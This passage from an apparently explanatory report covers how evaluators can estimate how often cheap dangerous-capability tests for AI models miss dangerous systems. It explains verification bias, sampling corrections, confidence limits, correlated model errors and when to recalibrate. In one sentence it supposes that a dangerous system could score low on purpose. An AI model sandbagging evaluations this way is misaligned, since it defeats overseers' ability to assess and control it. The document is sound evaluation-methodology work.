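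Checking the cleared group with a weaker test doesn't solve the problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the more reliable X-ray examination of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a blood clot. AI developers would make the same substitution if they took a model's incident-free use after release as proof that the cheap test had correctly cleared it. The model might be dangerous even if no one has misused it yet, or no one has noticed the misuse.

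Evaluators can correct for this by also running the costly test on some cleared systems, at least some of them chosen at random. If they test 22 of the 88 cleared systems and find one that is dangerous, they can estimate that four of the 88 are dangerous, since each tested system represents four. The estimated share of dangerous systems that the cheap test catches then falls from 100 percent to 7 out of 11, or 64 percent. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, that works this way.

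Evaluators can test a larger share of the systems that score just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. If they test half of those systems and a tenth of the lower scorers, each miss in the first group counts as two and each miss in the second as ten when they estimate the total. They should still test some low scorers, because a new tool could make one of them dangerous, or a dangerous system could have scored low on purpose.

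The correction is unreliable when misses are rare. In the example, a random sample of 22 cleared systems has a 42 percent chance of including none of the three dangerous ones. The sample would then show no misses, and the correction would leave the estimate unchanged. The simulation study that used the PSA example also found such corrections inadequate when a test misses few cases.

OpenAI's deep dives would produce a biased record of this kind if the company ordered them only after high scores.

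### How many clean results are enough

If evaluators test n cleared systems and find no dangerous ones, they can calculate the highest miss rate that is still plausible. The miss rate here is the share of cleared systems that are dangerous. With a miss rate of p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

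| Cleared systems tested, none dangerous | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A perfect record on 22 systems is still compatible with a miss rate as high as 13 percent. Evaluators would need 299 results without a miss to lower that limit to 1 percent. A single miss among the 22 would raise it from 13 to about 20 percent.

A cheap test can also have a low miss rate among cleared systems and still miss a large share of the dangerous ones. In the example with 100 systems, only 3 of the 88 cleared systems (3.4 percent) were dangerous, but those three were 30 percent of all the dangerous systems.

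The formula assumes that the costly test is always right. If it detects only 80 percent of dangerous systems, 22 clean results are compatible with a miss rate of 16 percent. The formula also assumes that the systems are independent, which they aren't if several come from one developer or share a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they have the same developer or architecture. If the cheap test is right about one member of a family, it is likely to be right about the others for the same reason, so testing them adds less information.

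Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of systems in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of five and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3. The 22 systems then count as about seven independent ones, and the highest plausible miss rate rises from 13 percent to about a third. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 900 systems instead of 299.

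Measured correlations between models can be as high as this. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify the same software packages and estimated a correlation of about 0.52, which made the five worth about 1.6 independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones. The first estimate is based on all the models' answers, right or wrong, and the second on the judges' errors. The correlation between misses of a dangerous capability could be higher or lower, and evaluators would have to observe several misses to estimate it.

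If a developer spot-checks one cleared model a year with a human trial, the miss rate could still be 45 percent after five years, even if all five trials were independent and found no misses. Developers could estimate the rate more precisely by pooling their results, but even a pooled record applies only to systems like those already tested.

### When to recalibrate

Evaluators should stop relying on a calibration, and collect new costly results, if any of these three things happens:

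- **The design changes in a way that could affect the two tests differently.** The previous section's examples include a new kind of training, a new harness and a move from advising people to acting alone.
- **The cheap score is outside the calibrated range.** In the five-model example, the range is 20 to 60.
- **A spot check fails.** A result above the prediction interval is more urgent than one below it, because it means that the calibration may already have cleared dangerous systems.

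Until evaluators have recalibrated, they should treat a low forecast as unresolved, not as a clearance. They have good reason to run the next spot check sooner if the questions drift or a larger budget produces unusual gains.

The first condition requires judgement. In a call for proposals that ran until April 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked which improvements made after training should trigger a new evaluation, and how to detect them reliably. It also asked when a cheap result should lead to a costly test. A version number is a poor guide to these decisions. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on trust benchmarks and found that scores changed by an average of 8 points, against about 2 expected from chance under a simple model. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse, so a newer generation isn't always an improvement on the last.

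Recalibrating may take more than one costly trial. Suppose the trial with the laboratory tool gives a precise ratio of 2.16. Evaluators could raise the whole line by 0.6, the difference from the forecast, but that assumes the tool helps equally at every exam score. Checking this assumption would take at least one more trial, with a system whose score is far from 45. A prediction interval for the new line would take even more trials.

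The money and time needed to recalibrate depend mostly on the costlier test. Ten attempts at The Last Ones cost about $850 at AISI's prices, so evaluators can afford to recalibrate a cyber test for every important model. For biological uplift, they may need hundreds of participants and several months for each new calibration point.

The strongest objection to the rule is that costly tests can't keep pace with new models. At recent rates, the leading model would change about five times between the first session of Hong and colleagues' trial and the publication of its results. Leading models also tend to score above the calibrated range, so the second condition alone could require a new trial for nearly every one.

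Part of the objection can be met. A spot check doesn't need to finish before the next model appears, because it tests the relation, which may outlast the model. Evaluators can also prepare participants and materials in advance and start a new trial after each major design change. Meanwhile, developers can keep precautions in place, as OpenAI did during the 25 days before it classified Astra as Critical.

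But these measures work only if the relation between cheap and costly scores lasts longer than a trial takes. If important design changes come every few months, evaluators will always be using a relation measured before the latest change. A high score on the cheap evaluation could still justify precautions or a costly test, but a low score would no longer be enough to clear a model.
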